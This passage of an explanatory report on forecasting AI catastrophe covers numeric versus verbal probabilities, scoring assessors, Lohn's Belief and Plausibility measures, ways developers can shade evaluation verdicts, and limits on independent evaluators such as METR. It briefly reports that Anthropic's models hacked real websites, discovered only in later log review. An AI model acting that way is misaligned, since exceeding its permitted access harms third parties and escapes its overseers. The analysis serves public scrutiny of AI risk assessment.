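Their argument also concerns what governments owe the public. A state that restricts AI development burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, and it owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition. A small change in an unverifiable number can also transform a cost-benefit analysis. With eight billion people alive, lowering the estimated chance of extinction from 1% to 0.01% reduces expected deaths from 80 million to 800,000. The high end of the experts' estimates is at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters' estimates.

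Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that officials get much from the numbers. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. For example, when Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which experts found bewildering.

### Numbers against "negligible"

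Defenders of forecasting reply that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but in words instead of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader can't tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion, or how much the restrictions would increase the risk. If the two writers gave numbers, people who disagreed could at least see how large their disagreement was.

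Friedman and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Good Judgment Project, make a similar point about foreign policy. Officials can sensibly support a risky decision only if they believe its chance of success is high enough to justify the risk. They therefore have to judge probabilities, and can only choose how clearly to express them.

Numeric probabilities also show when forecasters change their minds. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that would also have fit a probability of 34% or 70%.

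The reply shows that numbers communicate a belief better than words do, but not that the belief is accurate. The Ukraine forecast changed because troops and diplomats were moving, but forecasters get little comparable evidence about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that a government shouldn't multiply a 3% extinction risk by eight billion people as though the 3% had been measured. That justifies keeping the number out of a cost-benefit calculation, but not replacing it with "low", which would hide both the guess and the disagreement between estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

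They also apply their doubts unevenly. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small, or that restrictions would increase it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. Someone else may think developers should have to show that a dangerous product is safe, and a better forecast can't resolve that disagreement.

### Lohn's die

A single probability also does not show how much of it rests on evidence. In the CSET paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two other quantities, Belief and Plausibility, from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory.

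Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn shows that three questions about the next roll have different answers:

- Belief is how strongly the evidence supports a star. You know of one star among six sides, so it is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after you remove the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6, or about 67%.
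- Probability is a best guess. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might say 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three sides of the die you haven't seen. Rolling the die more carefully wouldn't narrow it, but if you looked at those sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the true probability.

Lohn describes the evidence with three shares that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, he ignores the share for ignorance and divides the first share by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3.

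The two teams in the invented example, who both estimated 15% after very different amounts of testing, might report:

| Team | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| One week | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 3% | 83% | 15% |

An official can see that the second team has ruled out very little. Lohn shows that the groups who disagree about the probability of extinction might still agree about the evidence for it. Both could hold a Belief of 0.05%, while the concerned group gives a probability of 25% and the sceptics give 0.1%, if the sceptics think they have much stronger evidence against a catastrophe. He doesn't claim that they do think this, because nobody asked them.

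The method has serious drawbacks, several of which Lohn acknowledges. The shares are still subjective, and experts have much less practice at estimating them than at estimating probabilities. The results also depend heavily on how an analyst combines the shares. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, one standard rule gives a Belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%.

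A Brier score also needs a single probability, so "Belief 3%, Plausibility 83%" is harder to score than "15%". Lohn's advice to officials is simpler than his mathematics and avoids most of these problems. He suggests that they keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. The second team would then have to say that it had little evidence either way.

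### Near-term questions about AI

Much of this dispute concerns extinction, but the assessments that officials read often raise questions that will be answered much sooner. One such question is whether a successor model will score at least 60 on a named test within six months. This is much like an IARPA question because it has a deadline and a clear outcome, and developers release models often enough for assessors to make many such forecasts. The probabilities also tend to be well above zero, so assessors can detect mistakes from the scores sooner than they could with probabilities near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones, and accept that success at this is evidence of skill at forecasting similar milestones.

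A forecasting question in a risk assessment needs wording as strict as a tournament's. "Will AI dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic by December?" would have been a poor question in 2026, when the company and METR disagreed about whether this had already happened. But strict wording can make a question less useful. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

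The 15% chance that the current model is already over the threshold concerns a present fact that the tests may have missed, while the rounding study covered only future events. Someone can settle the question by testing the model again with better tools, but if nobody does, the forecast may never be scored.

An assessor who accurately predicts when models will cross capability thresholds has shown that she understands how fast models improve. Officials could reasonably give more weight to her judgment about when safeguards should be ready. But the probability of catastrophe also depends on how many people would use a model for an attack and whether they would succeed, and her record is much weaker evidence that she can predict those.

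## Whether an assessor can be shown to have been wrong

An assessor can build up a record only if other people can tell afterwards which of her statements came true. Each statement has to give a date and describe an event clearly enough that two strangers would agree on whether it happened. Someone has to record the statement, and the rule for scoring it, before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasters check their wording by asking whether a clairvoyant who knew the whole future, but not what the writer meant, could tell whether the event happened.

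Here is how three typical conclusions do, if the assessors publish them and so create the record:

| Conclusion | Event | Date | Rule for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk is low" | Vague: a catastrophe of some kind | None | None, unless "low" has a numeric range |
| "Threshold not crossed" | Clear if the test and threshold are public | The day of the test | A later score above the threshold contradicts it |
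| "15% by June" | Missing: 15% chance of what? | Start or end of June? | Brier score, over many forecasts |

Nobody could score the forecast "15% by June" as it stands, even though it looks precise. A version that could be scored is "a 15% chance that someone gets this model to score at least 60 on the named test by 30 June".

Authors can also reinterpret vague words once the outcome is known, often in good faith. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suspect that analysts who wrote that something "may occur" later remember having meant more than 50% if it happened and less than 50% if it didn't. They didn't test this, but they cite Tetlock's finding that political experts misremembered even their numeric forecasts, by 10 to 15 points in the direction of what had happened. If the number was published, anyone can use it to correct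 the author's memory.

### A verdict that one test can refute

A categorical verdict can be easier to refute than a probability. Suppose the developer in the invented example publishes its test and its threshold of 60, and states that nobody can get the model to score 60 with up to 100 attempts at each task. If an outside laboratory follows those rules and gets 66, that one experiment shows the developer was wrong. If the assessors had instead reported a 15% chance that the model was over the threshold, a score of 66 would not refute them, because they had allowed for that outcome. They would, however, get a poor Brier score of 0.72 on that forecast.

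Whether later evidence can show that a developer was wrong depends on how the developer worded its finding. "The model scored 45 in our tests" stays true whatever anyone finds later. "Threshold not crossed" could refer to the score or to the model's underlying ability. If an outside team gets 66 with better tools, the developer can therefore reply that its verdict never covered those tools. A second score of 45 wouldn't prove the verdict right, because a more skilled team might still get a higher score.

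A public, numeric threshold doesn't always make it possible to show that an assessor was wrong. Anthropic has such a threshold for automated AI research, but nobody can show that the company's August verdict of "not yet by a factor of 2" was wrong, because people can reasonably disagree about the baseline, the measure of progress and AI's share of the speed-up.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose Dora puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and Emil puts it at 5%. A year without one is only weak evidence for Dora's estimate, because it had a 99% chance of happening if she is right and a 95% chance if Emil is. Even ten such years would have a 60% chance of happening if Emil were right.

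A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely on Emil's figure as on Dora's. Someone who had thought the two figures equally credible should then be 83% confident in Emil's. But this wouldn't refute Dora, who expected a catastrophe in one year out of a hundred.

A firmer conclusion takes many forecasts. Suppose an assessor has given a 1% chance to each of 110 independent events, and a checker wants to know whether the true rate is 5%. The checker decides in advance to reject the 1% if at least four of the events happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is

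1 − [(1 − p)¹¹⁰ + 110p(1 − p)¹⁰⁹ + 5,995p²(1 − p)¹⁰⁸ + 215,820p³(1 − p)¹⁰⁷]

The terms in the square brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three events. The formula gives the checker a 2.5% chance of rejecting the forecast if it is correct and p is 1%, and an 81% chance if it is wrong and p is 5%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning it has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast and at least an 80% chance of detecting the specified error. With fewer than 110 questions, no cut-off meets both conditions.

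A company that assessed four models a year for three dangers would need about nine years to collect 110 forecasts. The forecasts wouldn't be independent, because the same flaw in testing could affect many of them. If the correlation between any two outcomes were only 0.1, the 110 forecasts would provide about as much information as nine independent ones (110 / (1 + 109 × 0.1)). Testing smaller probabilities takes even more forecasts, about 1,100 to tell a true rate of 0.5% from a stated 0.1%.

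Most assessors give different probabilities to different events. A forum post, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, suggests calculating the score a forecaster should expect if all her probabilities are right and comparing it with her actual score. Someone who gives 10% to each of 50 independent events should expect a Brier score of 0.09. If ten of them happen, she scores 0.17, and a score at least that bad would occur only about 2.5% of the time if her probabilities were right. The post describes the idea as exploratory, and the method also needs many outcomes.

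### What to check instead of the catastrophe

Catastrophes are too rare to test an assessment against, but it can be tested against events that happen more often. In the earlier example of twenty groups, the modellers predict one attempt every year and one successful attack every fifty years. If the police recorded fifteen attempts in five years, the modellers would almost certainly have underestimated the number of attempts. If their prediction were right and the attempts were independent, fifteen or more would occur in only about one in 4,000 five-year periods.

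This would leave the other estimate, that 2% of attempts succeed, untested. Near misses can help test the later steps, because they show how often an attack or accident gets most of the way to serious harm. For instance, the police might stop a group that had already made a pathogen. But officials may disagree about whether this shows that the safeguards work or that the police were lucky. The count also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic, for example, learned that its models had hacked real websites only when it reviewed old records. So assessors should define a near miss in advance and predict how many will occur.

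Checkers can, with some effort, score reports that contain no numbers. Lehner and colleagues had readers infer probabilities from the wording of ten intelligence products, including the public judgements of two US National Intelligence Estimates. They then asked experts who had not seen the forecasts whether each event had happened. The experts could judge 144 events. Readers had inferred a probability of about 80% for 34 of these, and 28 of the 34 happened (82%). They had inferred about 60% for another 15, and seven of those happened (47%).

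The method also exposes vague claims. A 2007 estimate described outside actors as "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers inferred probabilities of 70% to 85% that outsiders would not be a major driver, so they read the likelihood similarly. But one expert judged the forecast wrong, and another couldn't answer because "major driver" was too unclear. Lehner and colleagues would count wide disagreement among readers as evidence that a statement was largely meaningless, and Anthropic's "low" might well produce such disagreement.

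Another substitute is to compare assessors who have answered the same questions, so that neither can blame a harder set. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, posted 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports on a prediction market, where participants bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so experienced analysts had to estimate the intended probabilities. The market was more accurate than the reports, but a later commentary disputed the comparison, mainly because it relied on these estimates. If the reports had given numbers, nobody would need to ask whether the forecasts were poor or had been misread.

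### How people judge a forecaster afterwards

Ministers, journalists and the public rarely use any of these methods. *Superforecasting*, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), describes how people replace the hard question of whether a judgement was reasonable with the easy question of whether it turned out to be correct. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that US intelligence agencies' judgement about Iraq's weapons was both reasonable and wrong, though he also found errors the agencies could have corrected.

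Another mistake is to treat any forecast under 50% as a prediction that the event will not happen. The assessors in the invented example gave a 40% chance that the next model would cross the threshold. If it does, a critic may call them wrong, though events given a 40% chance should happen two times in five. The closest experimental evidence is a study by the marketing researchers Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince, which found that people judge a 70% forecast to be more accurate than a 30% one, according to a press release, *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015). Participants focused on the team named in the forecast and neglected its opponent, even though, if there are no draws, a 30% chance that one team wins is a 70% chance that the other does. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are nearly always under 50%, so people may consider them inaccurate from the start.

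The format of a forecast also affects how much credibility a forecaster loses when an outcome judged unlikely occurs. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people that a volcanologist had described the chance of lava reaching a certain distance as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had travelled that far, and rated the expert again. Ratings fell in every group, but they fell most for "unlikely" and least for "20% likelihood". Putting the number after the word did little to reduce the fall. Participants also judged the expert more correct when they read only the number than when they read "unlikely (20% likelihood)".

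In a second experiment, with 243 people and predictions about floods and forest fires, a range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility about as well as a single figure of 20% did. In a third, there was no significant difference between a narrow range and a wide one. An assessor can therefore apparently admit uncertainty without losing credibility. However, the format didn't reliably change what people would decide, such as whether to evacuate a city or how much to pay for insurance.

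These experiments all tested forecasts that seemed to fail, but two later ones, with 859 people in total, also included successful forecasts. A financial adviser said that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or gave the chance as about 20% or 25%. The adviser who used a number kept more credibility when the price rose, but the one who said "unlikely" had more credibility when it fell. For forecasts that a rise was "likely", or had a chance of 70% or 75%, the format made no difference to credibility.

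Participants seem to have taken "unlikely" as clear advice not to buy and judged the adviser by whether that advice turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for this, the forecast's numerical accuracy was almost unrelated to the adviser's credibility.

If the same pattern holds for AI, an assessor who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" will gain credibility in each of the many years without one, but if one happens, she will lose more credibility than a colleague who gave a number. An assessor who cared only about her reputation in a typical year would therefore choose "unlikely" over a number. However, the experiments used probabilities of about 20%, and no participant had suffered a real loss.

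### Why analysts resist, and Friedman's answers

Analysts have reason to fear unfair blame. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes "accountability ping-pong", in which critics attack an agency for missing a threat and later for raising a false alarm, as happened to American agencies over the September 11 attacks and then Iraq's weapons. An agency can respond by warning more readily after a miss and less readily after a false alarm, but this exchanges one kind of error for the other without making analysts better at telling real threats from harmless ones. Tetlock and Mellers think such blame may also encourage agencies to obscure their records so that critics have less to attack.

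When Lehner and colleagues proposed measuring the accuracy of forecasts, some analysts objected that their real job was to help policymakers understand a situation. Others said that a good analysis can still produce a wrong forecast, or that an early warning is more useful than an accurate one that comes too late. Lehner and colleagues reply that they want to score large collections of forecasts, where bad luck on any one matters less. They also doubt that experts can learn enough by reviewing their own work. In one study, doctors who were 80% certain that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 18% of the time. An analyst can also give an early warning by assigning an event a 10% probability, and still be well calibrated.

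The hardest objection is that warnings can change events. If a government acts on a warning and prevents an attack, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Averaging over many forecasts won't fix this, because the errors all go in the same direction. An AI assessor could partly avoid the problem with a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a successful attack if the developer releases the model without further safeguards. If the developer then added safeguards, nobody could score the forecast, but it wouldn't count as a mistake.

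Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, divides opponents of explicit probabilities into three groups. Agnostics think judgements about international politics are too unreliable to be useful. Rejectionists think stating such judgements clearly does harm, for example by exposing analysts to unjustified criticism. Cynics want to escape criticism they deserve. Friedman has spoken to hundreds of practitioners and believes cynicism is uncommon outside the highest levels of government and punditry.

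He answers the agnostics that if nobody can judge a policy's chances, nobody can argue that one policy is more likely to succeed than another. To the rejectionists, he replies that vague judgements may expose analysts to more blame than numbers do, since critics can make vague work seem worse than it was. For example, General Gray meant "fair chance" as a warning about the Bay of Pigs invasion, but after it failed, President Kennedy complained that the Joint Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". He could hardly have said this if their paper had put the odds at 30%.

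In 2011, President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 30% to 95%. Obama said that the debate had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". Because the raid succeeded, we can't tell whether the advisers with low estimates or those with high ones would have been blamed for a failure.

In a review of *War and Chance*, a CIA analyst writing as Charles Heard (2019) admires the book's rigour but finds it naive about politics. Heard points out that policymakers remember their own history in a flattering way, so presidents' complaints about their advisers are weak evidence for using numbers. That applies to Kennedy's complaint. Heard also summarises Friedman as showing that failing to engage with uncertainty attracts blame as often as precision does. If so, analysts risk no more blame by using numbers than by using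 words, but numbers don't protect them from blame either.

Some practitioners prefer fewer categories to more precise numbers. An essay in The Cipher Brief proposes four categories instead of the current seven, arguing that analysts can't predict human behaviour to within five percentage points. Four categories would be easier to use, and people could still score the assessments if each category had a numeric range. But having fewer categories would lose some of the detail that good forecasters can provide.

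### Records an AI assessor would have to keep

Before anyone knows the outcome, an assessor who wants others to be able to check her work would need to save:

- the exact claim and its date, with a numeric range for every probability word;
- the version of the model and of the test, with the tools, time limits and number of attempts;
- each team member's own estimate and reasons, from before the group discussion;
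- the conditions behind the forecast, such as which safeguards the developer will use;
- the name of an outsider who will judge whether the event happened, ideally without seeing the forecast.

The assessor would later add the outcome to the record, along with any near misses, every revision of the forecast, and anything the developer or a government did in response. If the test contains dangerous information, an outside body could hold the records and publish only the scores.

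The model itself is the most important thing to keep for checking a verdict such as "not crossed". Developers replace their models every few months, and once a version is gone, nobody can run the test that might contradict the verdict. Checking probabilities depends most on keeping the complete list of forecasts, including those about models the developer never released. An assessor who publishes only 30 of her 110 forecasts could leave out every one that went badly.

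## How each format can be manipulated

A complete record shows how accurate an assessor was, but not whether she wanted a particular answer. Developers want to release their models, and outside evaluators want companies to keep giving them access. Either can bias a result without falsifying a test, because every assessment involves choices on which reasonable people could differ, and an interested party can make each one in its own favor.

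### Shading a verdict

The first opportunity for manipulation is the wording of the threshold. "Enables a novice to carry out the attack" is harder to meet than "materially helps a novice". A model that speeds up every stage of an attack, but leaves one stage too difficult for a novice, would meet the second threshold but not the first.

The developer chooses the tests and can revise them after seeing the results. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 61 of 100 tasks. The developer looks through the tasks, decides that ten were badly written, and discards them. If the model had solved nine of those ten, its score is now 52 out of 90, or 58%. The developer may be right about all ten, since tests often contain bad tasks, but looking for them only after an unwelcome score biases the result.

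A developer can also get a lower score by choosing when to stop testing. If a model would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run, a single run of 100 tasks gives a score below 60 about 46% of the time. A developer that reruns the test after every score of 60 or more has an 84% chance of getting a score below 60 within three independent runs, and can then truthfully publish that score. A developer whose model scores 45 on the first run can stop there, before anyone tries better tools.

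The same evidence may also support several categories. "Not crossed", "moved but not tripped" and "crossing not ruled out" could all be true of one model, and the author decides which one goes in the headline.

### Shading a probability

A developer can lower a panel's probability estimate by choosing who sits on it, without anyone lying or being pressured. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model is over the threshold at 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40%, for a median of 15%. If the developer had replaced the two most worried experts with people who said 8% and 12%, the median would be 10%. The choice of panel can matter more than the panel's discussion. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

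An organiser can also influence the experts she has by showing them a number before they give their own. In a 1974 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people who had watched what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Experts may resist a number from a wheel, but a statement such as "last year's panel said 5%" looks relevant, and sometimes it is.

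An author can manipulate a numeric probability by choosing which question it answers. A risk of 0.3% a year is also a risk of about 3% over ten years, and readers may react quite differently depending on which figure they see. An author can lower the probability further by asking only about the harm that would occur if all safeguards worked as intended.

After collecting the experts' answers, the author chooses how to summarize them. For the original five experts, the author could accurately report a median of 15%, a mean of 19%, or estimates "as high as 40%". Reporting the median as "14.8%" would add false precision, because the decimal suggests a measurement. In the Illinois experiment on the IPCC's vocabulary, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, so an author can probably make a guess look well supported by stating it precisely.

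A small distortion is harder to detect in a probability than in a clearly worded verdict, because no single outcome can show that an estimate of 10% should have been 15%.

### Motivated reasoning in words and numbers

Someone who deliberately manipulates an assessment knows that another answer would be fairer. Someone engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely believes her conclusion, but her wish for it affects how she weighs the evidence. She might check an alarming score for errors and accept a reassuring one without checking it. Anthropic could have unintentionally skewed the result when it followed up only with the staff whose survey answers implied a higher risk.

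Penalties and protection for whistleblowers may deter a liar, but they do little about an honest assessor who has talked herself into a conclusion. Preventing that requires procedures that work whatever she believes, such as fixing the number of runs in advance or having someone with no stake in the result decide which tasks to discard.

Earlier studies had mostly found that people judge probabilities in much the same way in words and in numbers. In *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, Piercey (2009) predicted that people who wanted a particular answer would be more biased when they used words. He also predicted that they would find their biased judgements easier to justify, because they could redefine a phrase later if things went badly. His experiment, set in accounting, where such motives are common, supported this. Piercey calls the behaviour "word-smithing".

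In the invented example, an assessor who hopes the model will be released might write that it is "somewhat possible" that the model has crossed the line. If another laboratory later shows that it had, she can say, and believe, that the phrase always allowed for a substantial chance. If she had written 5%, she could not say that, and knowing this might have led her to write 15% instead.

This is direct evidence that using numbers reduces motivated reasoning, but it comes from one experiment on accounting. The experiment compared the size of two biases, so the numeric judgements may still have been biased. Teams usually write AI risk reports, and their members might correct one another's bias or might share it because they all want the same model released.

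Words also let an author choose what to emphasise. Teigen (2022) notes in *Combining verbal forecasts* that people occasionally describe even a high probability with a negation, such as "not quite sure". An assessor who thinks a model is 85% likely to be dangerous could write that the danger is "not certain", which is true but draws attention to the chance that the model is safe.

### The colour-coded terror alert

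From March 2002 to April 2011, the US government rated the threat of terrorism with five colours, from green ("low") to red ("severe"). The colours had no numeric ranges, and the public couldn't see the intelligence behind a change in level. The national rating never fell below yellow, the middle category.

Many people suspected political motives, especially during the 2004 election campaign. On 1 August, three days after the Democratic convention, the secretary of homeland security, Tom Ridge, raised the threat level to orange for financial institutions in New York, New Jersey and Washington. Much of the surveillance behind the warning soon turned out to date from before the September 11 attacks. Ridge denied that politics had played any part.

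In his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, Ridge described another discussion a few days before the election, after Osama bin Laden had released a video. Two cabinet members wanted to raise the level. Ridge saw no good reason to, and wrote that he had wondered whether the proposal was about security or politics. The level stayed the same. Former colleagues rejected the suggestion that politics had played a part, and Ridge later played it down.

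A 2004 study by the sociologist Robb Willer compared terror warnings with Gallup polls and found that President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a warning. This suggests a possible motive to issue warnings, but doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

Officials also had a reason not to lower the threat level, since whoever lowered it would take the blame if an attack followed. The level for air travel went up in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. It was still at orange when the system ended, and people could learn very little from a warning that hardly ever changed.

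In their 2007 article *Color Bind*, political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen argued that the US color-coded terrorism alert system failed because it asked people to act on trust. The alerts seldom explained the threat or what to do about it, so they could work only if state governments and the public trusted the officials issuing them. A government task force reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst had lost confidence in it.

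Its replacement has alerts that describe the threat and expire on a stated date, so officials now need a reason to keep a warning in place rather than a reason to remove it. The new system still had categories ("elevated" and "imminent"), so the government evidently thought the missing explanations and expiry dates were a bigger problem than the categorical format. A percentage based on secret intelligence would have aroused much the same suspicion.

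### Caveats lost before the Iraq war

An author can also change a judgement by summarising it. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a much shorter white paper a few days later. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a 2004 report.

In the classified version, the agencies wrote "we judge that" Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, but the white paper stated this as fact. The agencies had also admitted to having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons before estimating a stockpile of 100 to 500 metric tons. The white paper kept an estimate of a few hundred tons but dropped the admission. It also omitted an objection from Air Force intelligence, which doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver biological weapons. The committee concluded that removing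 the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

An editor could make such cuts innocently, to save space or sound less bureaucratic. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements, although several Democratic members disagreed. Restoring the caveats wouldn't have fixed the estimate, because the committee found that most of the main judgements were overstated or unsupported even in the classified version.

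Numbers might have preserved more of the uncertainty in the summary, because "a 75% chance that Iraq has continued its programmes" is harder to turn into a plain fact than "we judge that Iraq has continued its programmes". But an editor can delete a caveat about the evidence, such as "little specific information", just as easily when it follows a percentage. Brinsa found a similar loss in Anthropic's August report, where the public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" lacked the doubts in the private version.

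### Why incentives gather at a boundary

Suppose a developer must delay a release by three months if its model scores 60 or more, and the delay would cost $50 million. Lowering the score from 61 to 59 would save the developer $50 million, while lowering it from 30 to 28 would save nothing. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to manipulate the score near the threshold, where the evidence is most finely balanced and a small change is easiest to defend.

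If the assessors report a probability instead, and officials weigh it alongside other considerations, understating a 15% risk as 13% changes little. To change the decision, the developer would probably have to distort the estimate much more, which a reviewer would be more likely to notice.

This advantage disappears if officials adopt a numeric acceptance limit. If a rule allows release only when the chance of a crossing is below 10%, moving an estimate from 11% to 9% is worth the same $50 million. It may also be easier than moving a score, since assessors can revise their judgement without running any tests.

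Numbers can be manipulated when a reward depends on which side of a cut-off they fall. In the 2000s, for example, Chinese cities counted "blue-sky days", on which an official air pollution index was no higher than 100, and the count affected how the government evaluated local officials. In a 2014 study, the economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found suspicious breaks in the reported figures at this cut-off in about half of the cities they examined.

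### Rewording the threshold

A company that can't change a model's score may still be able to change the threshold the score is compared with. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, one for AI that automates research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Critics suspect that companies reword thresholds because their models are approaching them. Mowshowitz worries that the updated weapons threshold is based only on whether AI can replace scarce human experts, and so leaves out other ways AI might help someone build a weapon.

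The usual defense of loosening thresholds is that many early ones were badly specified. Mowshowitz partly accepts this, arguing that if companies could never loosen a rule, they would have to avoid strict rules from the start. But he wants much stronger reasons for a change than companies now give, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule. He also expects companies to use their discretion to be stricter, by treating an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even when it is technically below it.

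Anthropic had reworded its AI-research threshold by July, and the company said in its amended share-sale filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold. This is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, because the new wording didn't prevent that verdict, though it could have delayed it. A company could answer much of the suspicion by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording the first time it uses a revised threshold. Readers could then see whether the revision had changed the outcome.

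### Who controls an outside review

Outside reviewers can catch many of these manipulations, provided the company doesn't control what they publish. In 2026, the terms differed from one review to the next, even for the same evaluator. METR worked under at least three sets:

| METR's work | Could a company block publication? | What could a company remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, February–March | No, but it could withdraw silently | Its own non-public information |
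| Review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, October | Yes | Anything, though it removed nothing |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November | No | Any non-public information |

The pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the report is unusually open about its weaknesses. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its private information. A company with an embarrassing result could therefore have left without readers knowing it had taken part. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

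METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable. But if an evaluator decides most doubtful cases in the companies' favour, its report will make them look better than it should, even if no company asks for special treatment.

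In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. That fear has some basis, but another source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

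Two days after that story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

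The November study was an early test of these terms. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

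The right to disclose redactions is valuable, because readers at least learn that they are relying on METR's judgement. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and a reader can't tell whether a company removed a passage to keep it from competitors or to avoid embarrassment. The redactions could not have misled METR, which saw the evidence, but they prevented everyone else from finding out whether METR had made a mistake.

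A company can also limit a review before there is anything to redact. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. During talks between the two organisations, a member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

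Developers can choose their evaluators, much as an organiser can choose a panel of experts. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator the same month. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the firm while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

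Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because outside scientists could judge the evaluators. When a company redacts most of the important evidence to protect its secrets, it removes this check.

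## How a verdict or a probability leads to a decision

Even with an honestly reported, well-checked probability, an official needs to know what a precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent before she can decide whether to take it. Meteorologists combine these three quantities in the cost-loss rule to advise fruit growers on when to protect a crop from frost.

### The cost-loss rule

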